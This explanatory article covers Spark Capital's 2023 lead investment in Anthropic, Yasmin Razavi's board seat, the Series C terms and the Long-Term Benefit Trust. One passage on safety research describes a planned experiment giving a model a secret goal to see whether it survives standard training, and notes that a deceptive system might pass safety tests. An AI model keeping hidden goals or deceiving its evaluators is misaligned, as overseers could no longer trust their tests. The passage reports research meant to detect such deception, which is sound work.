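# Spark Capital and its investment in Anthropic

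## Spark Capital and Anthropic before the 2023 deal

Spark Capital is a US venture capital firm founded in Boston in 2005, with offices there and in San Francisco and New York. It became known for early investments in consumer internet companies such as Twitter and Tumblr. In May 2023 it led a $450 million funding round for Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models. Yasmin Razavi, the partner behind the deal, joined Anthropic's board. Anthropic's shares began trading publicly in November 2026. By then, Razavi was the only outside investor among the directors (Ciobanu, 2026, *Povestea de succes a lui Yasmin Razavi, tânăra născută în Iran*). Her position is unusual because a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic can choose most of the board.

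### How a venture firm works

A venture firm buys shares in young private companies, mostly with other people's money. It raises that money in funds, each a separate partnership that usually runs for about ten years. The outside investors, called limited partners, commit a sum at the start and pay it in as the firm finds companies to back. They include endowments and foundations, as The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go* notes, and public pension plans. In April 2026 the Nebraska Investment Council, which invests that state's pension money, committed $15 million to Spark's ninth early-stage fund and $35 million to its sixth growth fund. Washington State's investment board committed $100 million to the same two funds, according to Palmisano of the trade site Connect Money.

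General partners are the senior people who choose the investments, negotiate the purchases and often sit on the companies' boards for years. A venture firm typically charges its limited partners about 2% of the fund a year and keeps about a fifth of the profits. In the slides for its April 2026 meeting with the Nebraska council, Spark Capital (2026) reported an unaudited return since 2005 of 32.0% a year before such costs and 25.7% after them.

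Most of the profit in venture capital comes from a handful of companies. If a company fails, the fund loses only what it put in, but a big success can return many times that amount, so a partner can sensibly back a company that will probably disappoint. By the end of 2025, Spark had sold or otherwise closed out 178 investments, turning $2.0 billion into $7.3 billion, and still held 260 others.

Companies sell new shares in rounds, usually a seed round and then Series A, B, C and so on. In each round, one investor, the lead, negotiates the terms, and the rest mostly accept them. The lead doesn't have to supply most of the money. It bargains mainly over price, but also over who gets paid first if the company sells for a low price, whether investors may buy into later rounds, what the company must tell them, and whether the lead gets a board seat.

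Investors and the company express the price as a valuation of the whole company. If investors put $20 million into a company that both sides agree is worth $80 million, the pre-money valuation is $80 million, the post-money valuation is $100 million, and the new investors own 20%. A founder who owned half the company now owns 40% without having sold any shares, a reduction called dilution. If a round sells a fraction *p* of the enlarged company, each existing holder's percentage is multiplied by 1 − *p*.

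Dilution doesn't necessarily make investors poorer. If the same company later raises $50 million at a pre-money valuation of $450 million, the new investors get 10%, and the first investors drop from 20% to 18%. Their stake, for which they paid $20 million, is now worth $90 million (18% of $500 million). They do lose voting weight, which matters to any investor that hopes to influence a company through several more rounds.

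### Spark's history and its move into later rounds

The Wikipedia article *Spark Capital* names Paul Conway, Santo Politi and Todd Dagres as founders in one passage and adds Bijan Sabet in another. Sabet was the partner behind the firm's early investments in Twitter, Tumblr and Foursquare. Politi was still at Spark two decades later. The Nebraska Investment Council's *Board Meeting Agenda* (2026) lists him as a co-founder and general partner presenting the new funds. Spark's later successful investments include the furniture retailer Wayfair, the virtual-reality company Oculus, the workplace chat service Slack and the crypto exchange Coinbase.

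Spark raised only early-stage funds for its first nine years. In 2014 it began raising growth funds, which invest in companies that already have customers and need money to expand, and these soon became larger than its early-stage funds. The fund sizes below come from Wikipedia, except for the 2024 row, which uses Spark's own slightly higher figures.

| Year | Early-stage fund | Growth fund |
|---|---|---|
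| 2005 | $265 million | none |
| 2008 | $360 million | none |
| 2010 | $360 million | none |
| 2013 | $450 million | none |
| 2014 | none | $375 million |
| 2016 | $400 million | $600 million |
| 2019 | $450 million | $900 million |
| 2021 | $700 million | $1.4 billion |
| 2024 | $770 million | $1.5 billion |

The purpose of the growth money seems to have changed. VCPost's *Spark Capital To End 2 New Funds With $2B* (2016) described it as a way to put more into the firm's own breakout companies. (The headline is wrong; the two funds came to $1 billion.) By 2026 Spark was telling pension investors that its early-stage and growth funds had limited overlap, so the growth team was mostly finding its own companies. One of these was Anthropic, in which Spark had no earlier stake.

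From its early-stage fund, Spark aims to own 15% to 20% of each company and almost always takes a board seat. From its growth fund, it makes 20 to 25 investments of $25 million to $100 million each, mainly in Series B and C rounds. It expects each to return three to five times its cost, and the best may return more. Spark's presentation gives no ownership target for growth deals and does not describe a board seat as standard. An investment of that size buys only a small share of a company already worth billions, so Razavi's board seat at Anthropic is more notable than it would have been in an early-stage deal.

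Spark had recently raised money when the chance to invest in Anthropic arose. Gunderson Dettmer's *Spark Capital Announces an Early-Stage Fund and a Venture-Growth Fund* (2022), a notice from Spark's lawyers, reports that Spark announced two funds that February totaling over $2.1 billion. Its next two funds, in 2024, totaled $2.3 billion. In Gunderson Dettmer's *Spark Capital Announces Spark Capital VIII and Spark Growth V Totaling $2.3B* (2024), Spark said it still made "a relatively small number of new investments each year."

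Spark has also kept its headcount small. In early 2026 it listed 14 investors, eight on the early-stage side, including Politi and Alex Finkelstein, and six on the growth side, including Razavi, Jeremy Philips, Will Reed, Clay Fisher and James Kuklinski. It reported $8.7 billion in committed capital. Figures of $12 billion or $13 billion also circulate, and presumably include gains on the funds' holdings.

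The Anthropic investment has since become part of how Spark raises money. In March 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Backer Spark Capital Targets $3 Billion in New Funds* called Spark the first venture firm to back Anthropic and reported that the target was 50% larger than its funds from two years earlier. Compared with the $2.3 billion in the lawyers' notice, the increase is closer to 30%.

### Yasmin Razavi

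Razavi grew up in Tehran, studied engineering at the University of Toronto and took an MBA at Harvard, according to *Yasmin Razavi*, her biography on Spark Capital's site. Most of the dates here come from an investor-directory profile, also titled *Yasmin Razavi* and partly in her own words. She was an analyst at the consultancy McKinsey from 2012 to 2014, then spent about a year at Index Ventures, a venture firm, where she covered gaming and Scandinavia. At Snap, the company behind Snapchat, she was a product manager for the technology the app uses to make money. She joined Spark in 2017, according to the profile.

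Little in Razavi's record before 2023 suggested that she would invest in an AI laboratory. She led Spark's investments in Marqeta, which runs the systems other companies use to issue payment cards and has since gone public, and in Deel, which handles payroll for companies with staff in many countries. Spark led Deel's Series B in 2020, and Razavi joined its board. Her investments also included several crypto businesses, among them Uniswap and Optimism. The closest to AI was Ada, a Toronto company that sells automated customer service. Spark led a $130 million round in Ada in 2021.

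The Anthropic deal was also far bigger than the ones Razavi was known for. Signal's *Investing Profile*, an entry in a database that founders use to find investors, gives her range as $5 million to $15 million a deal. Such entries go out of date, and Spark's growth fund clearly writes larger cheques. But Forbes' *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026) puts the Anthropic investment at five times the top of that range, and Razavi told the magazine it was the largest cheque Spark had ever written.

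### Spark's other AI investments

Spark says it has invested in AI for a decade, counting its investment in Cruise, the self-driving-car company that General Motors bought in 2016. Its investments in companies that build large general-purpose models are few and much more recent.

Adept was the one that most clearly competed with Anthropic. Its founders came from OpenAI and Google, and it trained models to operate ordinary software for users, as Anthropic later did with Claude. In March 2023, two months before the Anthropic announcement, Spark co-led Adept's $350 million Series B with the venture firm General Catalyst. For a time, Spark therefore held stakes in two companies that were training large models and hiring from the same small pool of researchers. It is unclear whether Razavi handled both investments. Adept appears in a list of companies in her Spark biography but not among the investments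 she credits to herself. The overlap did not last long. In mid-2024 Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and much of its team, and Spark's 2026 presentation shows only three model companies, Anthropic, Profluent (which designs proteins) and Generalist (which builds models for robots).

Razavi's other AI deals all came after Anthropic. In January 2024 Spark led a $28 million Series A for Qdrant, which makes a database for searching text and images by meaning. Developers often use such a database alongside a language model like Claude. Later that year she led the $80 million Series B of Pika, whose models generate video, a market Claude did not serve.

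MatX designs chips for large language models. Razavi led its Series A in 2024 and took a board seat. Anthropic is an obvious potential customer because it spends heavily on computing, and a director of both companies would have to recuse themselves from any negotiation between them. Neither Spark nor Razavi describes MatX as an Anthropic supplier, and in 2024 it had no chip on the market. A few other Spark companies are closer to the supply chain, including Scale and Handshake, which sell human-made training data to AI developers.

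### Anthropic in early 2023

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, led by the siblings Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president. The Amodeis left OpenAI amid concerns over AI safety, according to a Wall Street Journal profile of Razavi. Some of the founders had built GPT-3, the language model that made OpenAI's reputation among researchers. By early 2023 Anthropic had almost no revenue, but it had a working version of Claude, which it opened to business customers that March.

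They set the company up as a Delaware public benefit corporation. The directors of an ordinary company work for its stockholders, but those of a public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

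Delaware law lets directors of a public benefit corporation put its purpose ahead of profit in a particular decision without breaching their duty to stockholders, but it sets no rule for weighing the two. Only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the balance; the public cannot. An investor like Spark therefore could not count on the board to choose the most profitable course every time.

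Before Spark invested, rich individuals had provided most of Anthropic's funding. Forbes puts the company's early funding at $1.1 billion and names as backers Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the crypto exchange FTX. The rounds Anthropic announced total $704 million, with $124 million in 2021 led by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and $580 million in April 2022 led by Bankman-Fried. Google's purchase of a stake for about $300 million, reported in February 2023, would account for most of the gap. Because Google had already invested, The Information's description of Spark as the first venture firm to invest is safer than Razavi's own phrase, "first institutional investor."

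About $500 million of the 2022 round came from FTX. FTX collapsed that November, having used its customers' deposits to cover losses at Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and its Anthropic shares passed to the managers of the bankruptcy, who had to raise cash for creditors. They sold about two-thirds of the shares in March 2024 for $884 million, with an Abu Dhabi state fund as the largest buyer, and the rest within a few months for about $452 million. Together, the sales raised more than two and a half times what FTX had paid. Signal's entry still lists Bankman-Fried as a co-investor in the May 2023 round, but he was under indictment by then, so the list evidently includes Anthropic's earlier backers.

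By early 2023, Anthropic had lost its largest backer, FTX, just as it needed much more money. Potential investors in new shares also had to consider that FTX, now bankrupt, might be forced to sell its large block of existing shares at any time. This ought to have made fundraising harder, but there is little direct evidence of how much. Forbes attributes most venture firms' reluctance to the cost of competing with OpenAI. ChatGPT had come out the same month FTX failed, Anthropic could not afford to train Claude fully enough to compete with it, and investors were afraid of putting billions into a company that looked likely to finish behind OpenAI.

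## The May 2023 funding round

### Anthropic's pitch

Anthropic was still raising its Series C, its third main round of funding, when its slides for investors leaked in early 2023. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (2023), the company wanted up to $5 billion over two years to build models that it said in the slides "could begin to automate large portions of the economy." TechCrunch reported that April that Anthropic also predicted in the pitch that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be impossible to catch afterward.

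Together, these claims gave investors a reason to hurry. If AI was going to do much of the economy's work, the leading companies would be enormously valuable. If nobody could catch them, an investor who waited a few years might have to pay much more for the only shares worth having.

Anthropic raised the $5 billion it had sought in 2023 to cover two years, and then needed far more. *What is Anthropic?* (Confino, 2023) reports that Amazon announced in September 2023 that it would invest up to $4 billion. Together with the $450 million Series C, that nearly covered the target within months. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion in one round, thirteen times the 2023 target. Its revenue had by then reached an annual rate of $47 billion, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026). Customers clearly wanted the models, though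 revenue doesn't measure how much of the economy's work the models had automated.

The prediction that the leaders would become uncatchable is harder to judge, because it was mostly about the years after 2026. Anthropic did reach the leading group in time. *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) described an open contest by September 2025. After the May 2026 round, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in both valuation and reported revenue, though neither figure measures whose models were best.

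In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI systems help build their successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. So Anthropic evidently still thinks a lead could become decisive but doesn't consider its own secure.

### The case for and against investing

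Razavi told Forbes that she wrote two long investment memos to persuade the other Spark partners. Her main argument was the team. She called the investment "a big leap of faith" but pointed out that these were the people behind GPT-3.

In 2019, several of Anthropic's future founders worked out scaling laws, which describe how a model improves predictably as developers make it larger and train it on more data. According to Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, these results helped justify training GPT-3, and the same group led that work. An investor who accepted the scaling laws could reasonably conclude that Anthropic already knew how to build a much better model and mainly lacked the money.

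There was also some evidence that the team could repeat its success outside OpenAI. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic engineer, told Vox that the company had built something as capable as ChatGPT by May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic chose not to release it. It is unclear whether Razavi knew this when she wrote her memos.

A strong team was no guarantee, though. Adept, which Spark backed that same spring, had one too.

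Razavi also argued that language models would become infrastructure for other businesses to build on, with room for more than one supplier, as in cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google all ran large businesses. On this view, Anthropic could be worth a great deal without beating OpenAI. Anthropic's own pitch implied that a company still behind in 2026 might never catch up, so Razavi's argument was a safer basis for investing in the second-placed company.

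The firms that declined had good reasons. When Spark's deal became known, The Information reported that Anthropic had made very little revenue. Even in the summer of 2023, Claude had only hundreds of thousands of users, while ChatGPT had more than 100 million. OpenAI had also raised over $11 billion, mostly from Microsoft, by Vox's count. That was about ten times what Anthropic had raised before the Series C.

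Computing costs made this gap more serious. According to Anthropic, the computing power behind the largest models had been growing tenfold a year. If that continued, a company that could afford one generation of models would soon need several times as much money for the next. Investors in the Series C therefore had to believe that others would later put in billions more, before Anthropic had shown that it could earn the money itself. Without that money, Anthropic would have a good model that was quickly going out of date.

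Scaling laws made it more likely that spending more money would produce a better model, but OpenAI could use them too and had more money.

Waiting to invest in Anthropic was expensive but far from disastrous. The venture firm Lightspeed first engaged with Anthropic in January 2023, before Claude was public, and led its Series E two years later. By then the shares cost about $56 each, five times the Series C price, according to *Anthropic stock*, a page of funding data from Forge, a marketplace for private companies' shares. But Lightspeed also took much less risk, since Anthropic by then had products on the market and far more money behind it.

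### Menlo's decision not to lead

Menlo Ventures, another venture firm, joined the Series C but chose not to lead it. Anthropic did not include Menlo among the investors it named publicly, but Gunderson Dettmer's *Spark Capital Leads Anthropic $450M Series C* (2023), a notice from Spark's lawyers, lists it. Business Insider reported that Matt Murphy, the Menlo partner who handled the investment, later regretted not leading the round.

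A year after the Series C, Menlo Ventures led Anthropic's Series D with the largest cheque it had ever written. Forge lists the Series D shares issued in March 2024 at $27 and $30, against $11.23 for the Series C. At those prices, each dollar bought well under half as many shares as it would have the previous May. Leading the earlier round would probably have given Menlo a larger block of shares at the lower price, and perhaps the board seat that went to Razavi.

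If Menlo made a mistake, it was in how much of Anthropic it bought. Its stake was worth about $25 billion after Anthropic's stock market listing (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). The experience seems to have changed how the firm invests. "Now we're just fierce," Murphy said. By June 2026, the firm had put $100 million each into three young AI companies within a year (The Next Web, 2026).

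### The terms

Anthropic announced the round on 23 May 2023. Spark led, and the other named investors were Google, Salesforce Ventures, Sound Ventures and Zoom Ventures. Forge lists more than sixty investors, but its list is hard to trust because it includes FTX's venture arm, which was in bankruptcy by then and unlikely to be making new investments.

Spark reportedly supplied $75 million, about a sixth of the total. Sound Ventures, co-founded by the talent manager Guy Oseary and the actor Ashton Kutcher, put in $35 million, according to *Sound Ventures turned $435 million into a $7 billion Anthropic stake* (John, 2026). That leaves about $340 million from Google, Salesforce, Zoom, Menlo and the other investors.

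Some of these investors had commercial interests in addition to a financial return. Zoom announced that spring that it would build Claude into its video-calling product. Google rented out computing power, and The Information observed that large technology companies were investing in AI startups partly to secure future customers for that business. Spark had no such interest, so its return depended entirely on the value of its shares.

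Sound, which started a $240 million AI fund that spring, also reduced its risk of picking the wrong laboratory by holding stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Spark had no stake in OpenAI.

According to a Forbes video, Spark's cheque was its largest until then and came from a $1.4 billion fund. The firm therefore put a little over 5% of the fund into one company with almost no revenue. A total loss would have reduced the fund's returns, but its other investments could have made up for it.

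The shares also gave Spark some protection. According to Forge's data, Series C investors had a liquidation preference of one times their money. In a sale, they could either take back what they had paid before ordinary stockholders received anything, or convert their shares and take a percentage of the price. If Anthropic had struggled and sold itself for $2 billion soon after the round, Spark's stake of about 1.6% would have brought only $33 million, so Spark would have chosen to take back its $75 million. But the preference would have been worth little if Anthropic had run out of money and found no buyer.

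Anthropic described more modest plans in its public announcement than it had to investors. It said it would expand its products, support businesses using Claude, hire more people and do more safety research. It also mentioned a new feature that let Claude read hundreds of pages at once, and training methods to help its models handle hostile conversations and follow precise instructions. It did not mention automating the economy or AI companies getting too far ahead for others to catch up.

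The round also raised less than a tenth of the $5 billion. It gave Anthropic time to improve Claude and look for much larger investors.

### What the round valued Anthropic at

Reports of the valuation range from $4.1 billion to $5 billion. Most of the difference comes from whether the figure includes the new money.

The Information reported a pre-money valuation of $4.1 billion when Spark was leading a round of only $300 million. Adding the final $450 million gives a post-money valuation of $4.55 billion. Forge separately calculates the same post-money figure from the charters that Anthropic filed when it created new shares. Forge also divides the Series C into two blocks, of $296 million and $150 million, at the same price. The first block is close to the $300 million in the early report, so Anthropic probably agreed on that amount first and then found investors for another $150 million.

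The $5 billion in Forbes may be $4.55 billion rounded up, or it may count the new money twice. Kando's *Financial Transaction*, an entry in a funding database, gives $4.55 billion as the value before the investment, and adding the $450 million investment makes $5 billion. The valuation was most likely $4.1 billion pre-money and about $4.55 billion post-money. New investors bought just under 10% of the company, which reduced each existing holder's percentage by about a tenth.

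The price per share is more surprising, because Forge gives $11.23 for both the Series C and the Series B, which Bankman-Fried had led in April 2022. In the year between the rounds, ChatGPT had made language models famous and Anthropic had opened Claude to business customers, yet Spark paid no more per share than FTX had. The Information attributed the valuation to venture capitalists' enthusiasm for AI. If Forge's prices are right, that enthusiasm was only enough to keep Anthropic's share price from falling. FTX's collapse and doubts about Anthropic's ability to compete with OpenAI may have offset much of it, although investors could also have overpaid in 2022.

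Sources disagree about the size of Google's earlier investment. Confino puts it at $300 million for about 10% of the company, while The Information says $400 million. The higher figure is probably correct. Forge counts Google's purchase as part of the Series B, which it totals at $981.5 million, and subtracting the $580 million that Anthropic announced in 2022 leaves about $400 million. At $11.23 a share, $400 million would also have bought almost exactly 10% of the company, and $300 million only about 7.5%. The $400 million figure also brings Anthropic's funding before the Series C to the $1.1 billion that Forbes reported.

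### Raising money for frontier models

Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI saying they wanted a company that put safety first. Two years later they were asking investors for billions of dollars to build frontier models, the most capable of their time. Anthropic had drawn many staff and early backers from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways to do good. In the summer of 2023, Vox found that many people in the movement had serious doubts about Anthropic's plan.

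Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and former physicist, gave the company's main answer when he told Vox that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked by being able to do experiments on frontier models." Some failures may appear only in capable models, so researchers who work on weaker ones, or only on theory, could miss them.

In one planned experiment, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wanted to train a version of Claude with a public goal, such as being helpful, and a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. His team would then apply the industry's standard training method, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If the secret goal survived, developers could not rely on the standard method to remove deception. Kaplan thought training might remove simple deception because deception is inefficient. Hubinger answered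 that such a result might only mean the team hadn't tried hard enough to make the model deceptive. A weak model might be unable to keep a secret goal at all, in which case testing it would reveal little about stronger models.

David Krueger, a computer scientist then at Cambridge, doubted that such tests could give solid evidence even on the best models, because a deceptive system might pass them and other failures might be hard to trigger. He thought that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft should agree to stop building more powerful models. Kaplan's argument doesn't really address Krueger's doubts about testing. If Krueger is right, a company could run many experiments on its newest model, find nothing wrong and release it even though it is dangerous.

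Kaplan's argument also gives stronger support for safety researchers needing access to frontier models than for Anthropic having to sell them. Hubinger's experiment, for example, required a capable model but no customers. Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, a former Vox fellow who had talked to Anthropic's staff, worried that the company's desire to be known as a top laboratory would push it to release ever more advanced models. Anthropic's reply has to be partly financial. Frontier models cost more than universities could pay, no government was offering to fund such a laboratory, and venture investors wanted a business. This fairly describes the choices in 2023, but it implies that the need for money would influence what the company released.

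Anthropic's leaders also argued that a company behind OpenAI could do little to speed up a race. Vox's reporter compared this to saying that Pepsi has no effect on Coca-Cola. A challenger can make the leader move faster without overtaking it. The argument was also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's pitch, which asked investors to fund a place among the leaders. It no longer applied once Anthropic had caught up.

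Dario Amodei said that if one laboratory was conspicuously safer, its competitors would spend more on safety to avoid looking bad. As evidence, he cited rivals' growing interest in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. OpenAI published an interpretability paper that May, a few weeks after its researchers had presented a draft at Anthropic. The presentation shows that the two companies were sharing ideas, but not that OpenAI did the work because of Anthropic.

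The best evidence of Anthropic's restraint was its decision in 2022 to hold Claude back, which let OpenAI reach the public first. But Anthropic made that choice before it had venture investors to satisfy. It also hadn't made a commitment like the one Amodei had championed at OpenAI, which was to stop competing with and start assisting any other safety-minded project that came close to human-level AI first. Jack Clark, a co-founder, told Vox that he didn't want to make many such promises and that governments should set the rules. He called corporations' incentives "horrendously warped, including ours."

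Investors had some warning that Anthropic might put safety ahead of their returns. A couple of weeks before the round closed, Daniela Amodei said that the company might be wrong for anyone who cared only about returns, and that it was open about this when raising money. When Anthropic announced the round, it said it was changing its governance with its investors' support and would explain more in the coming months.

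## The board seat and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave the promised explanation in September 2023, in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. According to that document, the company amended its charter at the close of the Series C to change who chose its directors. It created Class T stock, which carries the right to elect and remove some directors, and gave it to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. It also added a board seat for Series C and later investors to fill. Razavi has held that seat ever since.

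Anthropic had planned for a trust before the Series C round. Its 2021 Series A documents included an earlier version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, which was not due to elect a director until 2023. The Series C investors were therefore joining a company that already planned to let people with no financial stake in it choose part of the board. The new seat meant investors would still have their own director once those people controlled the majority of the board.

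### Why Anthropic wanted a trust

Normally only stockholders elect and remove a company's directors, so the public cannot vote out directors who ignore its interests. Anthropic argued that this matters more when a company's conduct affects many people who have no dealings with it. Unlike customers and suppliers, who can bargain or go elsewhere, the victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model never had a contract to negotiate.

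Anthropic described the Trust as "a different kind of stockholder," one that would hold directors to account for their treatment of the public as well as for profits. It expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary business and focus on extreme risks, for example by making sure that executives had reason to test new models for catastrophic dangers before releasing them. The trustees can't delay a model themselves and can only influence that decision by choosing and replacing directors.

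### How the Trust works

The Trust has places for five trustees. Anthropic's board picked the original five after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny, who ran the policy research institute RAND; Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher; and three leaders of charities, Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson. Trustees serve one-year terms, and sitting trustees elect their successors.

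In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (October 2023), Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who designed the arrangement for the company, write that the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new appointments. The trustees can also ask Anthropic for any information or resources they reasonably need. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid work clearly out of proportion to its value.

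Anthropic must also notify the Trust before certain major steps, including transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or transferring a majority of its shares. In the 2024 version of the charter, the notice period for a transfer of half the voting power was five days, which gave the Trust very little time to study a deal and, if necessary, replace directors.

Morley and colleagues describe a five-member board on which the Trust would elect one director at first, then two, and finally three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years.

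The exact rule became public after Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, a site tracking AI companies' safety practices, obtained the charter from the State of Delaware in June 2024. A reader quoted the rule in a comment on his post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The last stage would begin on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The reader also said Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024. Unless the board was slow to record the milestone, the Trust could have elected a majority by the summer of 2025, but it did not do so until April 2026.

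Of the five original trustees, Matheny left in December 2023, Christiano in April 2024, and Bahl and Robinson in January 2026. By October 2026 only Shah remained, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Shah was then serving with Stubbs; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve.

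The fifth place had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of management and investors, with no equity in the company. As Cuéllar's move shows, a trustee who owns no shares may still hope for a senior job at Anthropic, and so have a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. There is no evidence that this affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee.

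### The board from 2023 to 2026

After the Series C, the board had four members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Razavi, and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds AI safety work. Vox reported that the Trust would elect a fifth that autumn, but its first appointee, Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the data company Confluent, did not join until May 2024. Anthropic announced at the same time that Muehlhauser was stepping down to focus on Open Philanthropy, so the board still had four members.

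Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, joined a year later. Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House, followed in February 2026. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, was the last to join.

| Date | Change | Directors in office | Trust appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Razavi joins | 4 | 0 |
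| May 2024 | Kreps joins, Muehlhauser leaves | 4 | 1 |
| May 2025 | Hastings joins | 5 | 2 |
| February 2026 | Liddell joins | 6 | 3 |
| April 2026 | Narasimhan joins | 7 | 4 |
| May 2026 | Kreps leaves | 6 | 3 |

When Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic announced that Trust appointees were now a majority. They held four of the seven seats, and the Amodeis and Razavi held the other three. Anthropic had not said who appointed Liddell, but the Trust must have, because without him its appointees would have held only three seats.

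The Amodeis and Razavi could all stay on the board because it grew from five seats to seven. On a board of five, three Trust appointees would have left only two seats for the three of them.

The Trust's appointees were a majority of the sitting directors for only a few weeks. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the Trust had not replaced him by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. The writer presumed that Kreps had a conflict of interest. In its stock market filing later that month, Anthropic described the Trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized" board. That was still correct because the Trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats, although only three of its appointees were in office.

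The vacancy made Razavi's vote unusually important. With six directors, a vote could end in a tie, and the chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. If the Amodeis had disagreed with all three Trust appointees, they would have won with Razavi's support and lost without it. No such split is publicly known.

### What an investor director can do

Razavi has one vote in seven on a full board. Like any director, she can question executives and see plans and accounts that ordinary stockholders can't. She also votes on board decisions, such as choosing the chief executive or changing the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for testing its models and guarding against dangerous ones. Anthropic consults the Trust before the board approves changes to that policy.

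Other directors do the more detailed safety work. In October 2026, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, both Trust appointees, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), which carried a Reuters report on the filing.

According to loops, earlier versions of the charter also gave the investor director special powers. Matters listed in a private agreement required approval from either 61% of the directors or the investor director. Three directors out of five is 60%, and four out of seven is 57%, so the Trust's appointees could not have met the threshold by themselves, even with a majority of the board. They would have needed Razavi or enough of the other directors to agree. But Razavi could not have blocked a measure that nearly everyone else supported.

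By the autumn of 2026 that rule was gone, and the charter gave the investor director a narrower power over some issues of new stock, such as shares for a new employee option plan. The board could go ahead without Razavi's approval, but that would trigger anti-dilution terms, which typically compensate investors by letting them convert their preferred shares into a larger number of ordinary shares. The extra shares would dilute the ordinary stockholders, including the founders and staff. Razavi may have other powers under the investors' rights agreement, which was not public.

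The seat also belongs to the investors as a group. Spark supplied only a small part of the Series C money, and later rounds brought in far larger sums, so it probably never had enough votes to elect Razavi without other investors. Venture investors often sign agreements to vote for a particular firm's candidate. Anthropic also had a voting agreement but had not published it as of early October 2026.

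### Razavi's duties and Spark's interests

As a director, Razavi owes loyalty to Anthropic and its stockholders as a whole, regardless of who elected her, and must also weigh the company's public purpose. But she is also a general partner at Spark, which has promised its own investors that it will try to make them money.

These duties usually call for the same decisions, since Spark does well if Anthropic does well. They could conflict over a costly safety measure. Suppose the board considered holding back a model for six months because of a risk to the public. Stockholders would bear much of the cost in lost sales, while most of the benefit would go to people who own no shares. Spark's fund also has a limited life, which gives the firm a reason to care about when Anthropic's shares become easy to sell and what they are worth then.

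The law would probably let Razavi vote either way, as long as she had honestly weighed the public interest. Her incentives therefore matter more than they would under a strict rule. The Amodeis, who are also directors, have such incentives too because they own large stakes. The ban on holding equity applies to the trustees but not necessarily to the directors they appoint.

Razavi has said little in public about safety or the Trust. Her published comments on the investment are mostly about Anthropic's team and the market for its models. Her votes are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether she has ever opposed a safety measure, argued for one, or disagreed with the Trust's appointees.

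### The dispute over the Trust's power

Critics doubt the Trust's strength mainly because stockholders can change it. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make a major change. The trustees and stockholders can agree to it, or a large enough supermajority of stockholders can make it without the trustees' consent. The trustees and directors could also agree to it until the Trust gained the right to elect most of the board.

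Stein-Perlman criticized the supermajority provision in May 2024, in AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic had not disclosed how large the supermajority had to be, and he thought a few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to reach it. Even if stockholders never used their power to remove the trustees' authority, the trustees might avoid doing anything stockholders disliked because they knew it was possible. Stein-Perlman also found the secrecy suspicious, because he saw little harm in publishing the percentages unless they made the Trust look weak.

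Anthropic's main defense, already given in 2023, was that companies rarely get something as new as the Trust right at the first attempt, so there had to be a way to fix it. The required supermajority would grow as the Trust gained power, making the arrangement harder to undo as the stakes rose. Morley and colleagues called the provision a failsafe that protected stockholders' interests against the trustees' actions. This protection is reasonable, since investors would otherwise have no remedy if the trustees behaved badly. But it also confirms part of Stein-Perlman's argument, because the same votes could defeat trustees who were doing what Anthropic had set up the Trust to do.

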